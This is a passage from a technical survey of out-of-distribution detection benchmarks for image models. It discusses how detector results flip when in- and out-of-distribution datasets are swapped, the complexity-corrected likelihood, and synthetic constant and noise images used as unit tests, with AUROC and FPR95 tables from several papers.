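The complexity correction adjusts the likelihood for how well an image compresses. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image and measures how well the model restores it. MSMA compares the model's responses to an image at several noise levels with its responses to ID images.

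The correction greatly improves the likelihood detector on CIFAR-10 → SVHN but makes it much worse on the reverse pair, so someone who tested only the first pair would wrongly conclude that the correction fixes the detector. Over all 12 pairs in the comparison, it lowers the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.451. For the other two combinations tested in both directions, the corrected detector's two AUROCs sum to 1.001 (CIFAR-10 with CelebA) and 1.000 (SVHN with CelebA). The corrected score apparently ranks the images in much the same order whichever dataset the model was trained on.

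### Twenty ordered pairs

Dauncey and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels). They compared the typicality test with their own gradient-based detector.

The gradient of an input's log-likelihood describes how the log-likelihood would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. After training, the parameters already suit the ID data, so an ID image should have a small gradient. A foreign image should have a larger one, much as an outlier pulls hard on a fitted regression line. The detector works as follows:

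1. For each layer $j$ of the model, with parameters $\theta_j$, compute the squared length of that layer's part of the gradient, $f_j(x) = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x) \rVert^2$.
2. On held-out ID images, find the mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ of $\log f_j$.
3. Score a new input by how improbable its values are under normal distributions with those means and variances:

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log \mathcal{N}\big(\log f_j(x);\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2\big)$$

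The layers need separate treatment because their gradients differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a single total would reflect only the largest.

The table gives the AUROCs for single images with Glow, the normalizing flow, as the generative model. Each cell lists the typicality test's AUROC first and the gradient detector's second.

| ID dataset | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD | GTSRB as OOD | CIFAR-10 as OOD | ImageNet32 as OOD |
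|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | – | 0.999 / 0.982 | 0.926 / 0.954 | 0.983 / 0.966 | 0.995 / 0.998 |
| CelebA | 0.874 / 0.988 | – | 0.820 / 1.000 | 0.773 / 0.946 | 0.925 / 0.988 |
| GTSRB | 0.347 / 0.986 | 0.651 / 0.926 | – | 0.642 / 0.913 | 0.806 / 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.860 / 0.875 | 0.368 / 0.516 | 0.671 / 0.755 | – | 0.725 / 0.738 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.892 / 0.801 | 0.286 / 0.300 | 0.555 / 0.997 | 0.415 / 0.438 | – |

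The typicality test scores 0.926 on SVHN → GTSRB but 0.347 on GTSRB → SVHN. It scores 0.773 on CelebA → CIFAR-10 and 0.368 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. Over the ten combinations of two datasets, the average difference between directions is 0.27 for typicality and 0.20 for the gradient detector. The gradient detector's largest difference is between CelebA → ImageNet32 (0.988) and ImageNet32 → CelebA (0.300).

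Overall, the gradient detector is clearly better. It wins 17 of the 20 pairs and has a mean AUROC of 0.852, against 0.726 for typicality. But typicality wins on SVHN → CelebA, SVHN → CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 → SVHN, so a researcher who used only these three pairs would see typicality win every time. If the researcher swapped the two datasets in each pair, the gradient detector would win all three, even though the datasets are the same.

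Some of these wins are narrow. On SVHN → ImageNet32, the gradient detector leads by only 0.002. A three-pair suite chosen at random is also unlikely to mislead, since typicality wins most of the pairs in only 52 of the 1,140 possible suites (4.6%).

The 17–3 result also depends on how the gradient detector combines its layers. When Dauncey and colleagues used Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling significance tests, the detector's lead over typicality shrank to 12–8. They describe the loss in performance as small, which is true for most pairs, but on ImageNet32 → GTSRB the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.448.

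Scoring five images together helps both detectors on most pairs but does not remove the asymmetry. Typicality still scores below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA (0.474), while the gradient detector rises to 0.953 on that pair.

With diffusion models in place of Glow, neither detector is clearly better overall. Each wins ten of the 20 single-image pairs, and the gradient detector's mean AUROC is only slightly higher (0.726, against 0.704). But typicality wins all four pairs with SVHN (house numbers) as the ID dataset, and the gradient detector wins all four with CelebA (faces). Researchers who trained models on only one of these two datasets would therefore recommend a different detector depending on which one they chose.

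Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the gradient detector does better with Glow because their Glow model has 1,353 layers to measure and their diffusion model has only 276. The quality of the generative model matters too. With a variational autoencoder that produced poor images, neither detector exceeded 0.67 on any pair with single images.

### Why one direction is harder

Swapping the datasets changes the result partly because some ID datasets are more varied than others. A model trained only on house numbers has to accept a narrow range of images, so almost anything else falls outside that range. Training on varied photographs requires a wider range, which may include many images from other datasets. The gradient detector's results with Glow fit this explanation well. Its average AUROC is 0.975 with SVHN as the ID dataset, 0.980 with CelebA and 0.948 with GTSRB, but 0.721 with CIFAR-10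 and 0.634 with ImageNet32.

The typicality test follows the pattern less closely. Traffic signs are a narrow subject, yet the test averages only 0.611 with GTSRB as the ID dataset, lower than with CIFAR-10. The AUROC of 0.347 on GTSRB → SVHN means that house numbers usually have likelihoods closer to the traffic-sign average than the traffic signs themselves do. The likelihoods of traffic signs must therefore spread widely around their average. The test depends on how much the likelihoods vary, and they can vary a lot even when a dataset's subject is narrow.

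*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers a second explanation, specific to likelihood. Models give high density to simple out-of-distribution images but never generate them. The paper explains this using local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change while remaining likely under the model. Simple images have a lower intrinsic dimension and so occupy much less volume, which means they can have almost no probability despite their high density.

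Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians. The ID component is a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The foreign component is a thin line, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. If the line has probability $\delta$, the ratio of the densities at the two centres is

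$$\frac{p(\text{line})}{p(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the density at the centre of the line is about 100 times that at the centre of the sheet, although only one generated sample in 10,000 comes from the line.

If the two are swapped, the line is the ID data and the sheet is foreign, with probability $10^{-4}$. The ratio $\sigma/\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon/\sigma$, and the density at the centre of the sheet is about ten billion times lower than at the centre of the line. To match the line's density, the sheet would need about a million times the line's probability. Nearly every generated sample would then come from the sheet, which can't happen with a reasonably accurate model. So likelihood can fail badly when the outliers are simpler than the ID data, but not when the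 ID data are simpler.

Kamkari and colleagues tested this on 32 ordered pairs, made up of every pair within a group of four greyscale datasets and every pair within a group of five colour ones. The greyscale datasets include MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or FMNIST (pictures of clothing) and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets). These are some of the AUROCs for likelihood alone:

| Pair | Flow | Flow, datasets swapped | Diffusion | Diffusion, datasets swapped |
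|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.146 | 0.996 | 0.087 | 0.996 |
| Tiny ImageNet → SVHN | 0.154 | 0.989 | 0.219 | 0.996 |
| FMNIST → Omniglot | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 |

The flow's AUROC is below 0.5 in one direction and above 0.5 in the other for 13 of the 16 combinations of two datasets, and it is never below 0.5 in both directions. The diffusion model's AUROC splits the same way for 11 of the 16.

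FMNIST → Omniglot is an exception, since likelihood fails with the flow but works with the diffusion model. The geometry makes the failure possible, but something else must also raise the density the model assigns to the particular foreign images in the test. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these models mainly capture fine detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which foreign images often share. They only conjecture that diffusion models behave similarly.

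Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with this account. When they replaced the ID test images with images generated by the model, the flow's likelihood failed on both FMNIST → MNIST (0.000) and MNIST → FMNIST (0.007), where it had been perfect on real digits. Simpler outliers can't explain why generated digits get lower likelihoods than pictures of clothing, because clothing is the more complex of the two. Kamkari and colleagues offer a possible mechanism for flows but regard the behaviour of diffusion models as an open question.

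### Detectors that work in only one direction

Low intrinsic dimension may identify outliers that likelihood misses, but using it alone as the detector fails when the datasets are swapped. With a flow, it gives an AUROC of 0.951 on FMNIST → MNIST and 0.936 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the two pairs on which likelihood is notorious for failing. The AUROC falls to 0.006 on MNIST → FMNIST and 0.014 on SVHN → CIFAR-10. An evaluation limited to the first two pairs would have missed these failures.

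Kamkari and colleagues therefore use two thresholds and flag an input if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low. The combined detector keeps the better result in each direction:

| Detector, with a flow | FMNIST → MNIST | MNIST → FMNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.951 | 0.006 | 0.936 | 0.014 |
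| Both | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.987 |

The results in the last row are somewhat optimistic. A detector with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues chose the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate and measured the area under the resulting curve. Finding the best pair requires the outliers, so a user with only ID data might do worse.

The same comparison showed that older corrections to likelihood can worsen detection when the outliers are more complex. Kamkari and colleagues write that researchers often regard these pairs as easy and leave them out, because plain likelihood already does well on them. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, likelihood scores 0.987, but the complexity correction reduces this to 0.771. A likelihood ratio, which subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model trained on corrupted images, reduces it to 0.302. When Kamkari and colleagues varied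 the weight of each correction, the settings that improved detection in the hard direction worsened it in the easy one.

Heng and colleagues, who applied the complexity correction to a diffusion model's likelihood instead of a flow's, measured 0.080 on the same pair. The correction makes the easy direction worse in both comparisons, but by very different amounts.

### One model for every ID dataset

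Swapping the datasets normally changes both the trained model and the role of each dataset. Keeping the model fixed separates the two effects. Heng and colleagues' detector, DiffPath, does this by using one diffusion model for every ID dataset.

DiffPath follows an image as the diffusion model gradually turns it into noise, and measures how fast the image changes and how sharply its path curves. It summarizes these measurements in six numbers. It then fits a probability density to the six numbers for the ID training images, and classifies an image with low density as out-of-distribution. This density is the only part of the method that depends on the ID dataset.

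Even with the same network in both directions, the results are lopsided. Heng and colleagues tried networks trained on four different datasets, as well as an untrained one:

| Network trained on | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CelebA → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.484 | 0.719 |
| SVHN | 0.482 | 0.706 |
| ImageNet | 0.502 | 0.807 |
| CelebA | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| Nothing | 0.426 | 0.577 |

CelebA → CIFAR-10 is easier in every row, so retraining can't be the only reason direction matters. A density fitted to varied photographs is probably broad enough to cover many faces, while one fitted to faces doesn't cover most other photographs.

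The high value of 0.897 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA needs a caveat, because that network had trained on faces, which are the outliers in this test.

Heng and colleagues also found that a mistake in resizing can hide the asymmetry. Their ImageNet network takes 64 × 64 images. Enlarging CIFAR-10's images to that size blurs them, while CelebA's larger images stay sharp when shrunk. With images resized this way, DiffPath scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA and 0.998 on the reverse. When they shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 before enlarging both datasets, the scores fell to 0.502 and 0.807. Blur separates the two datasets whichever is ID, so near-perfect results in both directions are a reason to check for artifacts.

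Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, argue that earlier comparisons of diffusion-based detectors did not separate the quality of the detector from differences in the network, the noise levels and the amount of computation. Their protocol requires the same network and preprocessing for every detector, puts noise levels on a common scale, and reports each detector's accuracy together with the amount of computation it uses.

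The protocol uses the same 12 pairs as Heng and colleagues. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as the ID dataset, paired with four outlier datasets: the other two, CIFAR-100, and a collection of textures. CIFAR-100 and the textures are never ID, so only six of the 12 pairs also appear in reverse.

Rouzoumka and colleagues also propose a new detector, Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS). It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once and records its internal activations at one or two points. The score measures how far these activations lie from the ID averages, allowing for the ID data's spread. The results below are for EDM, one of the two network designs they tested, trained on CIFAR-10. GEPC, another detector, checks whether the network treats flipped and rotated copies of an image consistently.

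| Detector | Network runs per image | Average over 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CelebA → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS (two points) | 1 | 0.916 | 0.468 | 0.988 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.796 | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.792 | 0.316 | 0.697 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.774 | 0.317 | 0.799 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.559 | 0.586 | 0.441 |

CFS has the best average by a wide margin and uses the least compute, but it does worse than random on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. DDPM-OOD is the best detector on that pair, even though it has the worst average. When the pair is reversed to CelebA → CIFAR-10, CFS ranks first and DDPM-OOD ranks last.

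Because averages can hide weak results, Rouzoumka and colleagues also take the worst result for each ID dataset and average the three. For CFS, the worst results are 0.468 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, 0.989 with SVHN and 0.986 with CelebA. Their average is 0.814, which still hides how badly the detector does in one direction.

Sharing one network across ID datasets favors some detectors over others. DDPM-OOD's two AUROCs add up to 1.03 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 1.03 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and 1.00 for SVHN and CelebA. For a detector that does not adapt to its ID data, the two would add up to exactly 1. DDPM-OOD's score is the network's error in restoring an image, and when the network stays the same, the ID data have little influence on which images get the larger errors, so the detector can't do well in both directions. With a separate network for each ID dataset, as in Heng and colleagues'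 comparison, its average over the 12 pairs was 0.746 instead of 0.559. The implementations also differ, so sharing the network may not explain the whole difference.

When Rouzoumka and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with networks trained on CelebA, CFS still had the best average. With EDM, CFS's result on CIFAR-10 → CelebA rose from 0.468 to 0.957, close to the 0.963 it reached on the reverse pair. But as with DiffPath, the network had been trained on the outlier dataset, in this case CelebA.

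### Pairs without a clear boundary

Some low scores may result from the choice of dataset pair rather than a weakness in the detector. Dauncey and colleagues see no meaningful boundary between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, since both consist of small photographs of everyday things. They also question whether a model trained on either dataset without class labels should reject natural photographs from other collections.

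This kind of overlap can be greater in one direction than the other. ImageNet includes dogs, frogs and trucks, so many CIFAR-10 images could reasonably count as in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet32. Fewer ImageNet32 images would count as in-distribution for a model trained on CIFAR-10, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have no counterpart among CIFAR-10's ten. Both detectors do worse on ImageNet32 → CIFAR-10, where the outliers mostly resemble the training data. With Glow, the typicality test scores 0.415 in that direction and 0.725 on CIFAR-10 → ImageNet32.

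Dropping these two pairs would hardly change the comparison between detectors. The gradient detector's lead with Glow would shrink from 17–3 to 15–3, and the detectors would still tie 9–9 with diffusion models. If we accept the broader objection and drop all eight pairs with CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32 as the ID dataset, the gradient detector leads 10–2 with Glow and 7–5 with diffusion models.

The objection doesn't apply to every failure, since traffic signs and house numbers plainly differ in content and the typicality test still scores 0.347 on GTSRB → SVHN. But it does fit the failures that remain when Kamkari and colleagues combine likelihood with intrinsic dimension. With a flow, their detector scores below 0.5 on only three of the 32 pairs: CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10. Each pair compares two collections of everyday photographs. With Tiny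 ImageNet as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the same detector reaches 0.831, although swapping the datasets doesn't make the boundary in content any clearer. It is probably responding to low-level differences between the images, such as their sharpness, and not to what they show.

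## Constant and noise images as test inputs

Some of the outliers in benchmark suites are synthetic images, made by filling an image with one random colour or giving each pixel its own random value. Researchers can generate as many as a test requires. Any detector for photographs should flag them. Papers often count a set of these images like any other dataset, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with noise. AUROCs on such images are often close to 0 or 1, so a single synthetic set can move an average more than several sets of photographs.

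### Two ends of a scale

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, made 40,000 noise images and 40,000 constant images. For each noise image, they drew all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 255. For each constant image, they drew only one value each for red, green and blue, and gave every pixel that colour.

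Constant and noise images are at opposite extremes of complexity. Each colour value is a number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. A constant image repeats the same three values, so it takes 3 × 8 = 24 bits to specify. A noise image takes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, because no value helps to predict any other. Photographs fall in between, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood detector identified noise perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but failed on constant images (0.024) and SVHN (0.083). On five other sets of colour photographs (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, traffic signs and two collections of faces), it scored between 0.582 and 0.663, so neither synthetic set was a good guide to its performance on these photographs.

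### Likelihood and file size

Serrà and colleagues suspected that likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is. To test this, they simplified noise images by replacing the pixels in each square block with the block's average colour, using blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. This reduces the number of separate values in an image from 3,072 to 768, 192, 48, 12 and finally 3, when one block covers the whole image. The log-likelihood under Glow rose as the blocks grew.

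Averaging lowers contrast as well as removing fine detail, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The standard deviation of the pixel values is about 74 in the original noise and about 2.3 with 32-pixel blocks, so the final images are all close to mid-grey. The result still supports the claim about complexity, because losing detail and losing contrast both make an image simpler.

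They measured each image's complexity by compressing it with a lossless format (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF) and recording the file size. They compared this with the image's log-likelihood under Glow and under PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the format, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

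Those correlations pool all the datasets, including the constant and noise images, and such extreme points can make a correlation look stronger than it is among photographs. A more direct check is to use file size as the detector, treating larger files as more likely to be OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, this gives an AUROC of 1.000 on noise, 0.000 on constant images and 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as Glow's scores. A perfect score on noise is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about its training data. The two detectors differ on traffic signs, where file size scores 0.356 and Glow scores 0.609.

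### Subtracting the complexity

If complexity distorts the likelihood, an obvious remedy is to subtract it. Let $C(x)$ be the size of the compressed image in bits and $d$ the number of values in the image. The corrected score of Serrà and colleagues is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - \frac{C(x)}{d}$$

Both terms are in bits per value. The first is the image's encoded length under an ideal code based on the trained model, and the second is its actual length after compression with the general-purpose compressor.

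The score is also a likelihood ratio:

1. Efficient codes give short files to common inputs and long files to rare ones. An ideal code gives an input of probability $p$ a file of $-\log_2 p$ bits.
2. We can therefore treat the compressor as a probability model of images in general, with $p_0(x) = 2^{-C(x)}$, or equivalently $C(x) = -\log_2 p_0(x)$.
3. Substituting this into the score gives

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{d}\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

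A positive score means the general model describes the image better than the model trained on ID data. If both models were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio gives the odds that the image came from the general model.

PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 needs an average of 0.25 bits per value for constant images, 2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images and 8.22 for noise, so plain likelihood puts the two kinds of synthetic image on opposite sides of the photographs. The correction subtracts the bits an ideal compressor would need, about 0.01 for constant images and 8 for noise, which gives scores of about 0.24 and 0.22. If the compressor needed 4 bits per value for CIFAR-10 photographs, their score would be 2.21 − 4 = −1.79, and both kinds of synthetic image would fall on the out-of-distribution side.

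### How easy sets raise an average

The table shows AUROCs for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST are greyscale, and FaceScrub contains images of faces.

| Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.006 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Omniglot | 0.001 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.002 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
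| FashionMNIST | 0.013 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.832 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.657 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub | 0.643 | 0.425 | 0.760 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.642 | 0.544 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.376 | 0.759 | 0.860 |
| Average of the last six | 0.520 | 0.569 | 0.743 |

The corrected score averages 0.860 over all 11 outlier sets, but only 0.743 without the constant, noise and greyscale images. Its lead over plain likelihood falls from 0.484 to 0.224. The typicality test depends even more on these five sets, and its lead over plain likelihood falls from 0.383 to 0.049 without them.

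Neither average is inherently the right one. Leaving out the three greyscale sets would hide a weakness, because they contain real images and plain likelihood fails on all of them. But the average over all 11 sets includes five that are so easy for the corrected score that they don't show how it handles colour photographs, which are what a CIFAR-10 model would mostly encounter.

On Tiny ImageNet, the corrected score has an AUROC of 0.589, lower than plain likelihood's 0.642. This result depends on the compressor, since the corrected score reaches 0.657 with PNG and 0.735 with JPEG2000. Tests on constant images and noise don't reveal this dependence, because the AUROC on both was 1.000 in all 12 combinations of training set, model and compressor that Serrà and colleagues tried. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, however, the AUROC ranged from 0.493 with JPEG2000 to 0.997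 with FLIF.

They trained models only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, so their results don't include SVHN → CIFAR-10. Heng and colleagues and Kamkari and colleagues later found that the correction makes detection worse on that pair.

### A ranking that depends on one synthetic set

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reused these outlier sets to compare a wider range of detectors, again with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. They also proposed a detector of their own, the white noise test. It takes the model's prediction for each pixel and subtracts it from the true value. If the model has learned the ID data well, the errors on an ID image should show little remaining pattern, while the errors on a foreign image may still contain traces of its shapes. The score measures this pattern as

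$$Q = d\sum_{l}\hat{\rho}_l^{\,2}$$

where $\hat{\rho}_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ positions apart in the sequence of pixel values. For images, they include only the distances that correspond to vertical shifts.

The table gives AUROCs with a PixelCNN++ model. The background ratio is the likelihood ratio against a second model trained on corrupted images. The means are over the ten sets in the paper's main comparison, one of constant images, one of noise and eight of real images.

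| Detector | Constant | Noise | Mean of all ten | Mean without constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.913 | 0.903 |
| Corrected score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.912 | 0.902 |
| Typicality | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Background ratio | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.818 | 0.904 |
| Likelihood | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.422 | 0.459 |

The background ratio ranks fourth across all ten sets, but without the constant images it ties with the top two detectors. The noise images don't affect the order, since every detector has a perfect score on them.

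When a variational autoencoder replaces PixelCNN++, the background ratio fails on noise instead of constant images, with an AUROC of 0.00 on noise and 0.84 on constant images. A suite therefore needs both kinds of image to catch this detector's failures, and it needs to test each model separately.

Wang and colleagues concluded that no detector was best in every setting. They also made a harder outlier set from the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10. On this set, the corrected score was best with PixelCNN++ (0.63), and the white noise test was best with the variational autoencoder (0.80). They suggest developing detectors for particular problems, using what is known about the likely outliers.

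Another of their experiments suggests that some pairs of real photograph datasets are also too easy. They replaced the deep network in the white noise test with a linear model, which predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The test still had an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and 0.99 on CelebA → SVHN. A detector can thus do well on standard pairs of photograph datasets by using differences in texture, without recognizing what the pictures show.

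### Newer generative models

*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that the dependence on complexity persists in rectified flows, a recent family of image generators. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds a related problem in a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. When the researchers added noise to photographs of textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. Restoration error, which approximates likelihood in such models, therefore doesn't reliably identify these images as out-of-distribution.

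*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows theoretically that raising the entropy, or randomness, of the outliers can systematically improve likelihood-based detection. This fits the results on the two synthetic sets, since noise has the highest possible entropy and constant images have almost none. A method based on this idea improved the order of the likelihoods on all ten dataset pairs tested, including pairs where likelihood is known to fail and pairs where it already worked.

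Other researchers attribute the problem to measuring likelihood on raw pixels rather than to likelihood itself. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of image features taken from a pretrained network. This performed on par with the best existing detectors. If they are right, results on constant images need not carry over to likelihood detectors that work on features.

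Synthetic sets still make up much of some evaluations. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains in detection with the typicality test on three outlier sets, but only one of them, SVHN, consists of photographs.

### Unit tests for image classifiers

Synthetic images can also trip up detectors that use a classifier's features. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, assembled 17 synthetic sets for detectors with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. Each has 400 images in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet images:

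- Four have a solid colour: black, white, random greys and random colours.
- Four have stripes, either three wide bands or up to 20 narrower ones.
- Four have unrelated neighbouring pixels. Three of these are types of random noise, and the fourth consists of ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.
- Five have smooth patches of colour or blobs, made by blurring noise or shuffled photographs.

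A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied up to 11 detectors to each of 26 classifiers. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and its relative version, RMDS, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the classifiers. All three are among the stronger detectors on natural images, although the Mahalanobis detector's results vary widely between classifiers.

The table compares six detectors on three classifiers: the transformer ViT and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and BiT. All three were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Each cell gives the mean FPR95 on 64 classes of natural images, followed by the number of failed unit tests. The cosine detector measures the angle between an image's features and the closest class average.

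| Detector | ViT | ConvNeXt | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9%, 0 failed | 47.2%, 1 failed | 67.8%, 11 failed |
| ViM | 32.6%, 2 failed | 41.5%, 4 failed | 40.7%, 0 failed |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5%, 0 failed | 49.6%, 4 failed | 50.0%, 0 failed |
| RMDS | 31.2%, 0 failed | 42.4%, 5 failed | 45.1%, 0 failed |
| KNN | 62.7%, 0 failed | 51.8%, 0 failed | 58.0%, 0 failed |
| Cosine | 46.0%, 0 failed | 44.2%, 0 failed | 51.6%, 0 failed |

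On ViT, KNN passes every unit test but is the worst of the six detectors on natural images. On ConvNeXt, ViM is the best of the six on natural images but fails four unit tests. In other cases, the two kinds of test give similar results. On ViT, the Mahalanobis detector is the best on natural images and passes all 17 unit tests. On BiT, MSP is the weakest on natural images and fails most of the unit tests.

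The result also depends on the colour of the constant image. On ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector accepts only 2.8% of images with a random solid colour, but 100% of black ones. Constant images with only random colours, like those of Serrà and colleagues, would have missed this. The 400 black images are identical once resized for the classifier, so they all get the same score and the detector accepts either all of them or none.

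### Why a black image can look familiar

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced many of these failures to the length of the feature vector. An image with little variation in colour often produces weak activations throughout the network, and so features $h(x)$ close to zero. As the features shrink towards zero, the Mahalanobis score approaches

$$\min_c\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

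which is the distance from zero to the nearest class average. This distance need not be large. The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of every class have the same spread, but in many classifiers the lengths of ID feature vectors vary much more than this assumption allows. ID images with long vectors then get high scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images can be high enough to accept a black image as well.

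The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance matrix and the score:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

After this step, only the vector's direction matters. This may also help explain why KNN and the cosine detector have no failures in the table above, since neither uses the length of the feature vector.

Müller and Hein reran the unit tests on 39 classifiers, including newer ones. The original Mahalanobis detector failed at least one test on 35 of them, and failed an average of 9.1 tests per classifier. Normalizing the features reduced these figures to 20 classifiers and 3.3 tests. On one ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, normalization only reduced the number of failures from 16 to 15, so the length of the feature vector can't fully explain the failures.

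Normalization also improved the average FPR95 on five datasets of natural outlier photographs for 41 of 44 classifiers, and it lowered the mean over all 44 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The weakness that the black images expose therefore also matters for ordinary outliers.

### Separate reporting

The case against synthetic images is that they are unrealistic and often trivial. Few systems will receive an image in which every pixel is independent, and a simple check of pixel variation would catch every solid colour without a detector. Adding such images to an average can make weak detectors seem adequate. On ViT, KNN accepts 62.7% of natural outliers, but averaging the 17 unit tests with the 64 natural classes lowers the figure to about 50%.

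Bitterwolf and colleagues reply that some of these inputs do occur. A broken or covered camera can send a black, white or grey image, and a classifier should not confidently name an object in it. Images from real faults are less uniform than the unit tests. A dark photograph usually contains some sensor noise, so a detector that passes the black test may still miss a covered lens, although failing the test is a clear warning.

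An average can hide such a failure. The ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis detector accepts every black image, but adding the black-image test to the 64 natural classes raises its mean FPR95 only from 49.6% to 50.4%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave the unit tests out of the average and separately report the number of failures, which should be zero for a strong detector.

This answers the objection about padding while keeping the warning about faults. It also suits what the tests can show, because a pass means little, as KNN's record on ViT shows, but a failure identifies a kind of input the detector can't handle and may point to the cause.

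The 10% pass mark is a convention, and Bitterwolf and colleagues leave users free to set another. With 400 images, an FPR95 near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a result just above the limit may be due to chance. On ConvNeXt, for example, a detector called Energy, which combines all the logits into one score, fails only one test, with an FPR95 of 10.8%.

The number of failures can also mislead, because several tests check for much the same weakness. For example, three of the Mahalanobis detector's four failures on ConvNeXt are on black, white and grey images. Naming the failed tests and giving the FPR95 for each would let readers see this overlap. It would also let someone who expects covered lenses but not random noise judge the detector by the relevant tests.

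## Which natural datasets serve as the outliers

Most outliers in benchmark suites are photographs from other datasets. These datasets differ in three ways: whether their labels are truly foreign, how far their content lies from the ID data, and whether their images also differ in style, resolution or source. Three datasets that researchers pair with CIFAR-10 show the differences:

| Outliers for CIFAR-10 | Classes | Content | Source |
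|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | New | Near | Same parent collection |
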